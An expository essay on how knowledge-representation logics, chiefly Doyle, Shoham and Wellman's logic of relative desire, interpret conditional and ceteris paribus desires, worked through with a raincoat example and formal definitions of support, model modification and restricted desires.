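# Conditional desires in knowledge representation: restricted and unrestricted readings since Doyle, Shoham and Wellman

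## What a conditional desire has to specify

A conditional desire is a desire that comes with a condition, such as "if it rains, I want a coat". People often state desires this way but seldom say which situations they cover. Someone who says she wants a coat if it rains thinks a wet walk with a coat is better than a wet walk without one. It is less clear whether she is also saying anything about dry days. This rarely matters in conversation, but it matters for a computer program that has to choose actions on her behalf, because its designer must decide which situations the program should rank based on the sentence.

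Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that designs formal languages for representing a program's knowledge and desires, took up such questions in the early 1990s. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) set out one of the first logics for them. It includes a small example about a raincoat that makes it easy to compare rival readings of a conditional desire.

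### Worlds and preference orders

The formal accounts start from atomic statements, sentences such as "I wear a raincoat" that the language does not break into smaller parts. A *world*, which some authors call a model or an outcome, assigns true or false to every atomic statement. A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which a given sentence is true, so "I wear a raincoat" expresses the set of all worlds in which I wear one. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, even if they are worded differently.

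A *preference order* ranks worlds, with w ≿ v meaning that world w is at least as good as world v. The order must be reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if w ≿ v and v ≿ u, then w ≿ u). World w is strictly better than v, written w ≻ v, when w ≿ v holds and v ≿ w does not. The two are tied, written w ~ v, when both hold. Philosophers have debated transitivity at length, and its best-known defence is the money pump, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dealer ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps, she has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer.

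Neither requirement forces the order to be *complete*, that is, to rank every pair of worlds. Doyle and colleagues don't assume completeness, but Wellman and Doyle (1991) do in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. In an incomplete order, an unranked pair differs from a tied pair, because an agent who ties two worlds has judged them equally good, while an agent who leaves them unranked has not compared them.

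### Why nobody writes the ranking down

With n atomic statements there are 2ⁿ worlds, which means 1,024 for ten statements and more than a billion for thirty. Nobody can rank that many by hand. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, add that the relevant criteria change from one problem to the next, so even a complete ranking would not stay useful for long.

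People get around the difficulty with general statements. In one of Doyle and Wellman's examples, a knitwear manufacturer ships more large garments to Denmark than to Sicily because Danes are taller than Sicilians. That claim is useful even though some Sicilians are tall and some Danes are short. "Wealth is better than poverty" works in much the same way. Such a statement covers a vast number of pairs of worlds at once, and the hard part is specifying which pairs.

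Formally, a general statement about desires is a constraint that a preference order either satisfies or violates. A set of statements entails a comparison between two worlds when every order that satisfies all of them contains that comparison. Wellman and Doyle treat sets of goals this way, and the result is normally a partial ranking consistent with many complete rankings.

Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that brings about some desired state, had long used a cruder representation, a goal that divides worlds into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Adopting a goal also committed the planner to pursuing it, but Wellman and Doyle consider only what a goal implies about desirability. This division gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that all reach the goal, or among plans that all fail to reach it. Wellman and Doyle use a stock example from planning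 research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has them still differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas, but under an analysis that treats the goal as the whole of the monkey's preferences, they are all equally satisfactory. Designers often compensated with heuristic evaluation functions, which are numerical scores for how promising a state looks. Wellman and Doyle object that such scores had no agreed meaning against which anyone could check them.

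The obvious repair, translating goals straight into the preference order, becomes unworkable with just two goals. "p is desirable" would then mean that every world with p is at least as good as every world without it, which is a very strong claim even for a single goal. Doyle and Wellman show the problem with jobs. Suppose high pay is better than low pay and short hours are better than long hours, both in this sense. The rule about pay makes a well-paid job with long hours at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the rule about hours makes the badly paid job at least as good as the well-paid one. The two jobs are therefore tied, so the agent cannot also prefer the well-paid one.

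Doyle and colleagues prove that, however many logically independent goals an agent has, this translation leaves at most three grades of outcome: all goals met, some met, and none met. With ten goals, a plan that achieves nine ties with a plan that achieves one. Most real plans achieve only some of their goals, so the translation fails just where a planner needs help.

### Other things being equal

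The all-against-all reading compares too many worlds. Someone who prefers high pay usually means that she would take the better-paid of two jobs that are alike in every other respect, not that any well-paid job beats any badly paid one. This is a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") preference, which compares two worlds only if they agree on everything the statement does not concern. On this reading, the rules about pay and hours no longer rank the well-paid job with long hours against the badly paid job with short hours, so the agent can add her own ranking.

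The idea predates its use in AI and originates in *The Logic of Preference* (1963) by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, which followed Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957). Both men had to account for the fact that the things people compare can often hold together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that one prefers having a dog to having a cat leaves open what happens when one can have both. Halldén and von Wright used a principle of expansion, which interprets "p is better than q" as "p without q is better than q without p". Under this principle, someone who prefers a dog to a cat ranks having a dog and no cat above having a cat and no dog.

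Expansion settles what to do with p and q but not with the rest of the world. For that von Wright added a principle of his own, amplification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out along with his four others. Take any atomic statement s that occurs in neither p nor q. Then "p is better than q" holds exactly when both of the following hold:

- "p and s" is better than "q and s";
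- "p and not s" is better than "q and not s".

Applying the rule to each unmentioned statement s in turn leaves only comparisons between worlds that match on all such statements. The preference must hold whether each s is true or false, so one circumstance that reverses the preference is enough to refute it.

Doyle and colleagues wrote in 1991 that formal theories of desire had been "conspicuously absent" from AI and philosophy alike, so they had either overlooked von Wright's work or thought little of it. Three years later, Doyle and Wellman acknowledged that their definition had been very similar to his. They objected that he had not dealt with the difficulties of defining "all else" solely by which propositional letters a sentence contains, and in their judgement his logic supported only the simplest inferences. Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007), in *Everything else being equal*, trace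 the same line from von Wright to the computer science of the 1990s. They distinguish this use of "ceteris paribus" from another, in which a preference holds when all other things are *normal* and may fail in unusual circumstances.

### The raincoat example

The example of Doyle and colleagues has two atomic statements, "I wear a raincoat" and "I stand in the rain". The agent's wishes come to three sentences:

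- **S1:** I want to stay out of the rain.
- **S2:** If I stand in the rain, I want to wear a raincoat.
- **S3:** If I do not stand in the rain, I want to wear no raincoat.

Two atomic statements make four worlds.

| World | Stands in the rain | Wears a raincoat |
|---|---|---|
| dry-bare | no | no |
| dry-coat | no | yes |
| rain-coat | yes | yes |
| rain-bare | yes | no |

S1 has no condition and is straightforward to interpret. The ceteris paribus reading holds the coat fixed and varies the rain, so it ranks dry-bare above rain-bare and dry-coat above rain-coat.

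Wearing a raincoat can't be treated the same way. By amplification, a plain preference for the coat would have to hold both in the rain and out of it, and S3 rules out the preference when the agent is out of the rain. A plain preference for no coat also fails, because S2 rules it out in the rain. Doyle and colleagues therefore conclude that this agent desires to stay out of the rain, but desires neither to wear a coat nor to go without one. She still has firm views about coats, but she can express them only as conditional desires.

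Economists and decision analysts describe this situation in terms of preferential independence. In multiattribute utility theory, which studies preferences over outcomes with several features, a feature is preferentially independent of the others when the ranking of its values stays the same whatever values the others take. In this example, rain is preferentially independent of the coat, but not vice versa. Wellman and Doyle describe their ceteris paribus condition as a form of this requirement, somewhat looser than usual because it allows a strict preference to weaken to a tie in some circumstances.

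When independence fails, Wellman and Doyle see several ways to restore it. One is to look for a deeper desire behind the stated one, such as "I am dry". That accounts well for S2 but leaves S3 unexplained, since the agent is dry in both dry worlds, with or without the coat. Another is to build the condition into the thing desired, making the goal "I am not in the rain, or I wear a raincoat", which is false only in rain-bare. A third is to state the goal conditionally, over only the outcomes in which it rains.

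Wellman and Doyle offer these as alternative remedies for one difficulty and leave a full treatment for elsewhere. The two remedies are not obviously equivalent. The goal with "or" in it applies to all four worlds and counts the dry ones as satisfactory. Whether the dry worlds then enter into any comparison depends on what else is held fixed. The conditional goal excludes them from the start.

"Unrestricted" can describe a desire with no condition at all, such as S1, or a desire that has a condition but also concerns cases where the condition is false. Doyle and Wellman draw a contrast of the first sort between "plain" comparisons, which range over everything, and "restricted" ones. Separate names for the two meanings avoid confusion. Here r stands for the condition, the "if" part of the sentence, so S2 has the form "p if r", where r is standing in the rain and p is wearing the coat.

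- An *unconditional desire* has no condition, and its comparisons range over all worlds.
- A *restricted conditional desire* compares only worlds in which r is true.
- An *unrestricted conditional desire* also constrains how worlds in which r is false are ranked.

S2 at least ranks rain-coat above rain-bare. If it is an unrestricted conditional desire, it might also rank dry-bare and dry-coat against each other, or rank one or both of them against the rain worlds, which would be a *cross-condition comparison*. There are 24 ways to order the four worlds without ties or gaps, and 12 of them violate S2 because they place rain-bare above rain-coat. Does S2 also rule out any of the other 12 because of where they place the two dry worlds?

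## Comparing propositions with everything else held equal

Whether S2 ranks the dry worlds depends on how a statement about sentences determines a ranking of worlds. This is easiest to specify for unconditional desires.

### Why partial successes end up tied

The crudest method is the all-against-all reading, which Doyle and Wellman call simple lifting. For two sets of worlds P and Q, P ≿ Q holds when every world in P is at least as good as every world in Q. A sentence p is then desirable when p ≿ ¬p, where ¬ means "not". The two-jobs example showed the drawback of this reading, and Doyle and colleagues call the general result the "no tradeoffs" theorem.

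Suppose p ≿ ¬p and q ≿ ¬q. Let w be any world with p but not q, and let v be any world with q but not p. The first preference implies w ≿ v and the second implies v ≿ w, so w and v tie. Any other world w′ with p but not q also ties with v, so by transitivity w and w′ tie.

This last step is a bigger problem than the jobs example suggests, because it makes all worlds with p and without q equally good, whatever else is true in them. A well-paid job with long hours is then just as good down a coal mine as in a pleasant office. An agent with these two desires can't care about anything else when exactly one of them is satisfied.

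Adding more desires doesn't help. Suppose world w meets goal A and world w′ fails goal B. Some third world meets B but fails A. World w is at least as good as this third world because of A, and the third world is at least as good as w′ because of B, so w ≿ w′. If w and w′ each meet some goals and fail others, the same argument also gives w′ ≿ w, so the two are equally good. The argument requires only that each goal can hold without the other, a condition that Doyle and Wellman call semi-independence. The 1991 version of the theorem assumes full logical independence, which also requires that the two goals can hold together and fail together.

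### Goals relative to a description

Wellman and Doyle published the first repair a few months before the logic of relative desire. They describe outcomes by a list of attributes, which they call a *framing*, and no two outcomes may have the same description. A proposition is a *goal* in a framing if, whenever two outcomes differ on that proposition and agree on all the other attributes, the outcome where it is true is at least as good. It is a *strict goal* if it is a goal and its negation is not, which means that the outcome where it is true is strictly better in at least one of these comparisons. The other attributes can have more than two values, so they can include a price or a travel time.

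Whether a proposition is a goal therefore depends on how the outcomes are described. If the attributes are whether the agent wears a coat and whether it rains, wearing a coat is not a goal, because the agent prefers the coat only in the rain. Wellman and Doyle then describe the same outcomes differently.

| World | Coat | Coat and dry | No coat and dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry-bare | no | no | yes |
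| dry-coat | yes | yes | no |
| rain-coat | yes | no | no |
| rain-bare | no | no | no |

Rain-coat and rain-bare are the only two worlds that differ in the first column and agree in the other two. The agent prefers rain-coat, so wearing a coat is now a goal, even though her ranking of the worlds has not changed. The two dry worlds still differ in whether she wears a coat, but they also differ in the other columns, so the definition does not compare them.

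Wellman and Doyle show that if neither a proposition nor its negation is a strict goal in one framing, then some other framings make the proposition a strict goal and others make its negation one, unless the proposition is neutral in every framing. A designer who can choose the attributes freely can therefore also choose many of the goals.

### From sentences to pairs of worlds

The logic of relative desire uses the atomic statements of the language as its attributes. It also compares any two sentences, whereas the earlier definition compared a goal only with its negation. Doyle and colleagues therefore need a rule for determining which atomic statements a sentence concerns.

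The *support* of a sentence is the smallest set of atomic statements that determines whether it is true. The support of "I wear a raincoat and I am not in the rain" contains both "I wear a raincoat" and "I am in the rain". The support of "I wear a raincoat, and I am either in the rain or not" contains only "I wear a raincoat", since its truth doesn't depend on whether I am in the rain. Sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same support, so rewording a desire does not change its meaning.

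The next step is *model modification*. For a world m and a sentence p, m[p] is the set of worlds that make p true and agree with m on every atomic statement outside the support of p. Suppose m is rain-bare:

- m[coat] contains only rain-coat, because the rain must stay as it is.
- m[dry] contains only dry-bare, because the coat must stay as it is.
- m[dry or coat] contains dry-bare, dry-coat and rain-coat, because both atomic statements are in the support and neither has to stay as it is.

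The last set would be the same if m were dry-bare, which already satisfies the sentence. Doyle and colleagues mention an alternative in which a modification changes as little as possible, as in theories of counterfactuals. In the simplest case, the only modification of a world that already satisfies the sentence would then be that world itself.

In the central definition, sentence p is *desired over* q, written p ≥ q, when for every world m, each world in m[p ∧ ¬q] is at least as good as each world in m[¬p ∧ q]. Here ∧ means "and", and ≥ compares sentences, whereas ≿ compares worlds. The preference is strict, written p > q, when p ≥ q holds and q ≥ p does not. This requires only one pair in which the p ∧ ¬q world is strictly better, and all other pairs can be ties. A sentence p is a *desire* when p ≥ ¬p, that is, when for every m, each world in m[p] is at least as good as each world in m[¬p].

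To see the definition at work, take "I wear a raincoat" as p and "I stand in the rain" as q, and add a third atomic statement that Wellman and Doyle use, "My dog has no fleas". There are now eight worlds. The sentence p ∧ ¬q describes a dry agent in a coat, and ¬p ∧ q describes a wet agent without one. The support of each consists of the coat and the rain, so the dog must stay as it is. The claim "coat over rain" therefore comes to two comparisons:

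- dry-coat is at least as good as rain-bare when the dog has fleas in both worlds;
- dry-coat is at least as good as rain-bare when the dog has no fleas in either.

Eight worlds form 28 pairs, and the claim covers only these two. The agent in the raincoat example accepts both comparisons. By S1, dry-coat is better than rain-coat, and by S2, under any of its readings, rain-coat is better than rain-bare. She therefore strictly desires wearing a raincoat over standing in the rain, even though she desires neither wearing a coat nor going without one.

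Compound sentences produce more comparisons. In *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie and Doyle (2002) work through a rule with four features, under which "f2 and not f4" is preferred to "f3". The preferred worlds have f2 and lack f3 and f4. The less preferred worlds have f3, along with both f2 and f4, f4 without f2, or neither. Each of these three patterns of comparison covers two pairs of worlds, because the feature f1 can be true in both worlds or false in both.

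### Inferences the definition supports

Several inferences follow immediately, including *contraposition*: if p ≥ q, then ¬q ≥ ¬p. Someone who desires a dog over a cat also desires having no cat over having no dog, because both claims compare worlds with only a dog to worlds with only a cat. Doyle and colleagues prove a version with an extra sentence r on both sides: if p ∧ r ≥ q ∧ r, then ¬q ∧ r ≥ ¬p ∧ r.

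The definition also implies von Wright's amplification, which he had to assume as a principle, for any atomic statement outside the support of both p and q. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on a graphical language for conditional preferences, describes the 1991 logic as similar to von Wright's but able to support more complicated inferences.

Awkwardly, if p implies q, both p ≥ q and q ≥ p hold automatically, because no world has p without q and so there is nothing to compare. Sentences that are always true or always false therefore count as desires, though not strict ones. Doyle and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether any reasonable semantics can avoid this.

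The definition solves the problem that made simple lifting fail. If an agent desires two different atomic statements, p and q, then with everything else fixed, the world with both is at least as good as the other three, and the world with neither is no better than the other three. The desires don't rank the world with only p against the world with only q, so the agent can rank those two however she likes. With ten such desires, a plan that achieves nine is at least as good as a plan that achieves eight of the same nine, if the plans are otherwise alike. Two plans that each achieve a goal the other misses remain unranked.

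It also follows that "p and q" and "p or q" are desires. The first requires the world with both p and q to be at least as good as each of the others, and the second requires each of the others to be at least as good as the world with neither. Doyle and colleagues extend the rule for "and" to conjunctions of atomic statements and their negations, provided the two desires share no atomic statement.

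They state the rule for "or" more broadly, for any two sentences whose supports don't overlap, but that version is false. Suppose someone desires "a job in Boston and a flat in Boston", and also desires a car. She might still prefer having only the job to having only the car. "Both the job and the flat, or a car" is true when she has only the car and false when she has only the job. Its support contains all three atomic statements, so the definition requires comparing these two worlds, and the sentence is therefore not a desire. The rule holds for atomic statements, because each can be true or false in only one way once everything else is fixed.

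### Why a compound desire may not break into parts

The reverse inference, from a desire for "p and q" to a desire for p, fails even for atomic statements. Doyle and colleagues give this ranking of four worlds:

{p, q} ≻ {¬p, ¬q} ≻ {p, ¬q} ≻ {¬p, q}

The best world is the one with both p and q, so "p and q" is a desire. But neither p nor q is a desire on its own. For p to be a desire, {p, ¬q} would have to be at least as good as {¬p, ¬q}, and it is worse. Likewise, q is not a desire because {¬p, q} is worse than {¬p, ¬q}. For example, someone may want both shoes and still prefer walking barefoot to walking in one shoe.

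The same problem arises with "or". Two friends, Ann and Bill, may agree that one of them should bring a car to a picnic and that a second car would be a nuisance. If two cars are still better than none, "Ann brings a car or Bill brings a car" is a desire. But "Ann brings a car" is not a desire, because it makes things worse when Bill has brought one.

This matters for planning programs, which routinely split a goal into subgoals and pursue them separately. If a program splits "p and q" in the shoe example and runs out of time after achieving p, it leaves the agent worse off than if it had done nothing. Doyle and colleagues conclude that a planner that splits goals this way either risks acting against the underlying preferences or adds unstated assumptions that change them. They don't recommend banning the practice. A designer can justify it by adding assumptions about which preferences are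 independent of each other, or can defend it as a rule of thumb.

### Chains of preference

The ranking of sentences is not transitive, even though the ranking of worlds is assumed to be. The awkward consequence above gives a quick counterexample. Let "true" stand for a sentence that is true in every world. Then "rain over true" and "true over coat" both hold automatically, since there is nothing to compare. If ≥ were transitive, "rain over coat" would follow, which requires rain-bare to be at least as good as dry-coat. But the raincoat agent ranks dry-coat above rain-bare.

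The failure also occurs when the middle sentence can be either true or false. In a second example from Doyle and colleagues, p ≥ (p or r) ∧ q and (p or r) ∧ q ≥ r both hold, but p ≥ r does not. The first two claims together rank p without r above r without p when q is true, but when q is false, no chain of comparisons connects the worlds that p ≥ r compares.

Transitivity does hold for atomic statements. Suppose someone desires a dog over a cat and a cat over a rabbit. To conclude that she desires a dog over a rabbit, we must compare the dog and the rabbit both when she has a cat and when she does not.

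- *Without a cat:* a dog alone is at least as good as a cat alone, which is at least as good as a rabbit alone.
- *With a cat:* a dog and a cat are at least as good as a dog and a rabbit, since she desires a cat over a rabbit. A dog and a rabbit are at least as good as a cat and a rabbit, since she desires a dog over a cat.

Each step changes two animals and leaves the third as it is. The argument works because there is only one way to make each atomic statement true or false while everything else stays the same. A compound sentence can usually become true in several ways, so the world at the end of one step might not be the world at the start of the next.

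Von Wright had made transitivity one of his basic principles, and in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972) he still held that ceteris paribus preferences between states of affairs are transitive, though he denied that they put all states into a single line. The failures of transitivity in the 1991 logic don't make an agent vulnerable to the money pump, which works by swapping one outcome for another, because the ranking of outcomes remains transitive. But they mean a program can't safely combine two stored preferences without checking the form of the sentences.

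### Letting the context decide what stays equal

Three years later, Doyle and Wellman replaced support with a more general notion. They objected to von Wright's way of defining "all else" by the propositional letters in a sentence. Under his definition, for example, adding "and it is either raining or not" to a sentence stops the rain from being held fixed, even though the addition doesn't change the sentence's meaning.

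The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related defect in amplification, that it can't be combined with substitution, the rule that a logical law stays valid when one replaces a letter throughout with another formula. For example, replacing s with p in amplification turns the clause that "p and not s" is better than "q and not s" into the claim that "p and not p", a contradiction, is better than "q and not p".

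Support removes the first of these difficulties, since empty additions no longer count, but it still depends on which statements the language treats as atomic. Suppose someone likes wearing a coat in any weather but cares more about staying dry. If the atomic statements are "I wear a coat" and "I stand in the rain", wearing a coat is one of her desires. If we replace the second with "I am dressed for the weather", which is true when she wears a coat in the rain or goes without one in the dry, the language can still describe the same four worlds. But holding the new statement fixed means comparing wearing a coat in the rain with going without one in the dry, and she prefers the latter. Wearing a coat is therefore no longer a desire, although her ranking of the worlds is the same.

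As a safeguard against this, Wellman and Doyle had claimed that a proposition that is a goal in an *exact* framing, one in which every combination of attribute values is possible, is a goal in every framing. Both framings here are exact, but the proposition is a goal in only one of them, so the claim can't be right without some further limit on the framings.

Doyle and Wellman's answer is to stop deriving "other things being equal" from the language and make it a separate part of the theory. An *equivalence relation* sorts worlds into classes. Every world is in exactly one class, and two worlds are equivalent when they share a class. A *contextual equivalence* assigns an equivalence relation to each set of propositions, so the classes can change with the propositions under comparison. The new definition is that p ≥ q holds when w ≿ v for all worlds w and v such that:

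1. w has p and lacks q;
2. v has q and lacks p;
3. w and v are equivalent in the context of the two propositions "p and not q" and "q and not p".

Van Benthem and colleagues build their own logic on this idea, which they describe as dividing the worlds into classes and comparing only worlds within the same class. *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) takes a related approach, deriving preferences between states of affairs from preferences over alternatives that are complete for the context.

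Which sentences are desired over others now depends heavily on the choice of equivalence. If all worlds are equivalent in every context, desires again follow the all-against-all reading, and the no-tradeoffs theorem applies. If each world is equivalent only to itself, no two different worlds are compared, so every sentence is desired over every other. The useful equivalences lie between these extremes, and the definition does not determine which one to use.

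Contraposition holds whatever the equivalence is, and so does the rule that if one sentence implies another, each is desired over the other. The rules for combining desires need more structure. Doyle and Wellman show that they hold for a class of equivalences they call *cartesian*, which behave much like a set of independent attributes, and for propositions that concern separate attributes.

When some combinations of properties are missing, holding everything else equal can leave people unranked relative to each other. In one of their examples, people are tall, medium or short, and thin, trim or fat, but all short people are fat and all fat people are short. Suppose taller is better and thinner is better, other things being equal. These preferences don't determine how a short, fat person compares with the others, because none of the others is short or fat. Adding a short, trim person, even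 a fictitious one, would make a comparison possible. A tall, trim person would rank at least as high as the short, trim one, who would rank at least as high as the short, fat one.

Missing combinations can also make the old and new definitions give different results. In Doyle and Wellman's reconstruction, the 1991 definition uses two equivalence relations, one for "p and not q" and one for "q and not p". It compares w with v only if some third world is equivalent to w under the first relation and to v under the second. The 1994 definition uses a single relation and requires no third world. Doyle and Wellman report that the two definitions agree in some cases but not others.

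When every combination of atomic statements is possible and the single relation ignores exactly the statements that at least one of the other two ignores, the third world always exists and the definitions agree. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose an agent compares "I take the train and read" with "I don't take the train and I listen to the radio". In one world she is on the train, reading and not listening to the radio. In another she is off the train, listening and not reading. The old definition needs a third world in which she neither reads nor listens. If that world is impossible, the old definition leaves the first two worlds unranked, while the new one compares them directly.

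A contextual equivalence could even make the raincoat a desire by putting each dry world in a class of its own, much as the framing in the table did. The condition "if it rains" would then be hidden in the choice of equivalence. Doyle and Wellman instead leave the equivalence unchanged and state the condition separately, as a restriction on which worlds the comparison covers. Other logicians went further and listed, in the preference statement itself, what stays fixed.

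## Restricting a desire to the worlds where its condition holds

The 1991 logic already had a way to separate a condition from the thing desired. Doyle and colleagues define "p over q" for all worlds, then repeat the definition for any smaller set of worlds M. They say p is desired over q *in M* when, for every world m in M, each world of M in m[p ∧ ¬q] is at least as good as each world of M in m[¬p ∧ q].

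When M is the set of worlds in which a sentence r is true, they write p ≥ᵣ q and read it "p over q given r". As before, the strict version, p >ᵣ q, also requires that q ≥ᵣ p not hold. An unconditional desire is the special case in which r is true in every world.

On this reading, S2 becomes "coat over no coat, given rain". Only rain-coat and rain-bare have rain, so m must be one of those two. Whichever it is, m[coat] contains only rain-coat and m[no coat] contains only rain-bare. S2 therefore comes to a single comparison, and so does S3:

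- **S2:** rain-coat ≿ rain-bare
- **S3:** dry-bare ≿ dry-coat

Because each has only one pair to compare, the strict versions simply replace ≿ with ≻.

Some linguists and philosophers think "if" has the same restricting role in ordinary English. Dorothy Edgington (2025), in *Indicative Conditionals*, traces the idea to David Lewis, who discussed sentences like "Usually, if there is fog here, it lifts before noon". Here "if" restricts "usually" to the foggy cases. In S2, "if it rains" likewise restricts the pairs of worlds that the desire compares.

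Edgington's account of conditional desire is also restricted. She writes that to desire B if A is to prefer "A and B" to "A and not B". In her example, someone with a very small chance of winning a prize wants a friend to tell Fred straight away if she wins. She prefers winning and having Fred told to winning and not having him told. But she may not want it to be true that "either I don't win, or you tell Fred", because by far the most likely way for that to come true is for her not to win.

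### What follows from a restriction

A weak desire still holds when its condition is narrowed. If r′ implies r, then "p over q given r" implies "p over q given r′", because every pair of worlds compared under r′ is also compared under r. Someone who wants a coat if it is rainy therefore also wants one if it is rainy and windy.

S2 also commits her to wanting a coat when it rains and she is about to swim. If she would rather not have one then, S2 is false of her, and she has to say "if it rains and I am not about to swim" instead. The restricted reading cannot express a desire that holds in only most of the cases where its condition is met.

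A strict desire can become weak when its condition is narrowed because, as Doyle and Wellman point out, the narrower condition can exclude every pair of worlds in which the preference was strict. Suppose a coat helps in heavy rain but makes no difference in drizzle. Then the agent strictly wants a coat if it rains, but only weakly wants one if it drizzles. A program that stores only the strict desire can infer that a coat will do no harm in today's rain, but not whether it will help.

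Strengthening also gives a test for unconditional desires, since "p over q" holds exactly when "p over q given r" holds for every r. A desire that holds under every restriction also holds unconditionally, because one possible r is a sentence that is always true and so excludes no worlds.

Two restrictions are often enough, much as in von Wright's amplification. If r has no atomic statement in common with p or q, "p over q" holds exactly when it holds given r and given not-r. This shorter test fails if r overlaps with p or q. For example, if the desire is "I want to be in the rain" and the condition is rain, neither restriction leaves both rainy and dry worlds to compare. The desire therefore holds vacuously under both, even for someone who hates rain.

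"p over q given r" holds automatically whenever p or q is incompatible with r. If r is impossible, every sentence is desired over every other given r. Doyle and Wellman note that every proposition is also trivially a desire given itself and given its negation.

This makes some ordinary remarks hard to express. "If I am standing in the rain, I want to be out of it" is sensible, but on the restricted reading it is true of everyone, including people who love the rain. Such trivial desires are never strict, so a program can at least avoid acting on them by checking that the condition leaves some pair of worlds to compare.

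The last of these results is that if "p over q" does not hold, then q is strictly desired over p given some r. When the desire fails, there is a world w with p and not q, and a world v with q and not p, such that w is not at least as good as v. In a complete order, v must then be strictly better than w. The condition r can be the sentence "everything is exactly as in w, or everything is exactly as in v". This leaves only w and v to compare, so q is strictly desired over p given r.

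The 1991 proof relies on this step from "not at least as good" to "strictly worse", although the logic allows incomplete orders. If a language has one atomic statement p and the agent leaves its two worlds unranked, p is not a desire, but no restriction makes ¬p a strict desire. Doyle and Wellman avoid the problem in the 1994 version of the theorem by assuming completeness.

If the order is complete and neither p nor ¬p is a desire, one restriction makes p a strict desire and another makes ¬p a strict desire. In the coat example, rain and dry weather are natural restrictions. In other cases, the only suitable condition may be a list of two complete descriptions of the world, which nobody would think to state. Doyle and colleagues connect this result to framing, since removing worlds amounts to choosing a framing without those outcomes. An agent's desires can therefore change when she learns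 something, even if her ranking of worlds stays the same.

### "Given rain" and "and rain"

A condition can also be added with "and", by writing "p and r over q and r" instead of "p over q given r". Both versions compare only worlds in which r is true, but they differ in which atomic statements stay fixed. In the "and" version, the atomic statements in r belong to the support of the sentences being compared, so they can differ between the two worlds. In the "given" version, r only selects which worlds count, and its atomic statements stay fixed unless they also occur in p or q.

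The two versions agree for S2, because an atomic statement like "I stand in the rain" can be true in only one way. Doyle and colleagues show that they can differ when r is "r1 or r2". For a concrete case, let p be "I have a coat", q "I have an umbrella", r1 "it rains" and r2 "it snows". The condition is then true in three kinds of weather. "Coat over umbrella, given rain or snow" requires three comparisons:

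- in rain without snow, only a coat is at least as good as only an umbrella;
- in snow without rain, only a coat is at least as good as only an umbrella;
- in rain and snow together, only a coat is at least as good as only an umbrella.

In the paper's list, the third comparison has r1 and r2 both false. This must be a misprint, because the condition is false there.

"A coat and rain or snow, over an umbrella and rain or snow" requires nine comparisons, because having only a coat in any of the three kinds of weather (rain, snow or both) must be at least as good as having only an umbrella in any of them. An agent might prefer an umbrella in rain alone to a coat in rain and snow together, because the combined weather is so much worse. That preference violates one of the nine comparisons but is compatible with all three in the "given" version.

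Doyle and colleagues prove that the "and" version implies the "given" version when r shares no atomic statement with p or q. The "given" version does not imply the "and" version, as this example shows. Translating "if it rains or snows" with "and" therefore adds a claim about which weather is better, which the speaker may not have intended.

Edgington's formula, a preference for "A and B" over "A and not B", resembles the "and" version. But her preferences between propositions depend on how likely each way of making them true is, as the prize example shows, so the formula isn't a ceteris paribus comparison.

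### What S2 and S3 leave open

On the restricted reading, 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four raincoat worlds satisfy S2, which does not constrain where the dry worlds are ranked. S3 rules out the half that put dry-coat above dry-bare, leaving six. S1 requires two further comparisons, and the table shows which of the six rankings satisfy them.

| Ranking, best to worst | dry-bare over rain-bare | dry-coat over rain-coat |
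|---|---|---|
| dry-bare, dry-coat, rain-coat, rain-bare | yes | yes |
| dry-bare, rain-coat, dry-coat, rain-bare | yes | no |
| dry-bare, rain-coat, rain-bare, dry-coat | yes | no |
| rain-coat, dry-bare, dry-coat, rain-bare | yes | no |
| rain-coat, dry-bare, rain-bare, dry-coat | yes | no |
| rain-coat, rain-bare, dry-bare, dry-coat | no | no |

Only the ranking dry-bare ≻ dry-coat ≻ rain-coat ≻ rain-bare satisfies all three sentences. Once dry-coat is above rain-coat, S3 puts dry-bare above both and S2 puts rain-bare below both, so the comparison between the two coatless worlds adds nothing. The three sentences determine this order even if the logic allows unranked pairs, because together they rank every pair.

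The last row describes someone who loves the rain and would rather be wet without a coat than dry without one. She agrees with S2 and S3. A program given only those two sentences can choose her clothes once the weather is known, but it can't determine whether to send her outside.

Adding more desires restricted to r or to ¬r would not help. Given any set of such desires and a preference order that satisfies them all, we can move every world with r above every world without r and keep the order within each group. The new order is still reflexive and transitive, and it satisfies the desires because each of them compares only worlds within one group. The same holds if we move the r-worlds below the others. The desires therefore entail neither that a world with r is above a world without r nor that it is below. The argument also works for strict desires, and it does not require the original order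 to be complete.

It does depend on every desire being restricted to one side of the same condition. "If it is windy, I want to be out of the rain" is also restricted, but to windy worlds. It compares windy worlds with rain to windy worlds without rain, so it can connect the two groups. S1 has no condition, so it connects them in all weather.

A restricted desire doesn't apply to cases where its condition is false, which can matter a great deal when an agent can make the condition false. Edgington describes a doctor who tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse smothers the patient. On Edgington's view, a conditional command has the force of a command only if its condition is true, so the nurse can't claim to have carried out the order. But the order alone doesn't rank the patient's death below her survival. A program with only that instruction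 would need a separate desire that the patient live, just as it needs S1 to represent its user's preference for staying dry.

### Knowing the condition and supposing it

Doyle and colleagues introduce restrictions because some logically possible worlds may be "epistemically or constitutionally impossible". A planner's knowledge, or its designers' knowledge when they built it, can rule out such worlds, and the planner should not have to rank them. For example, a robot in a building without stairs should not have to rank worlds in which it falls down stairs. On this account, "given rain" means that the agent knows it is raining.

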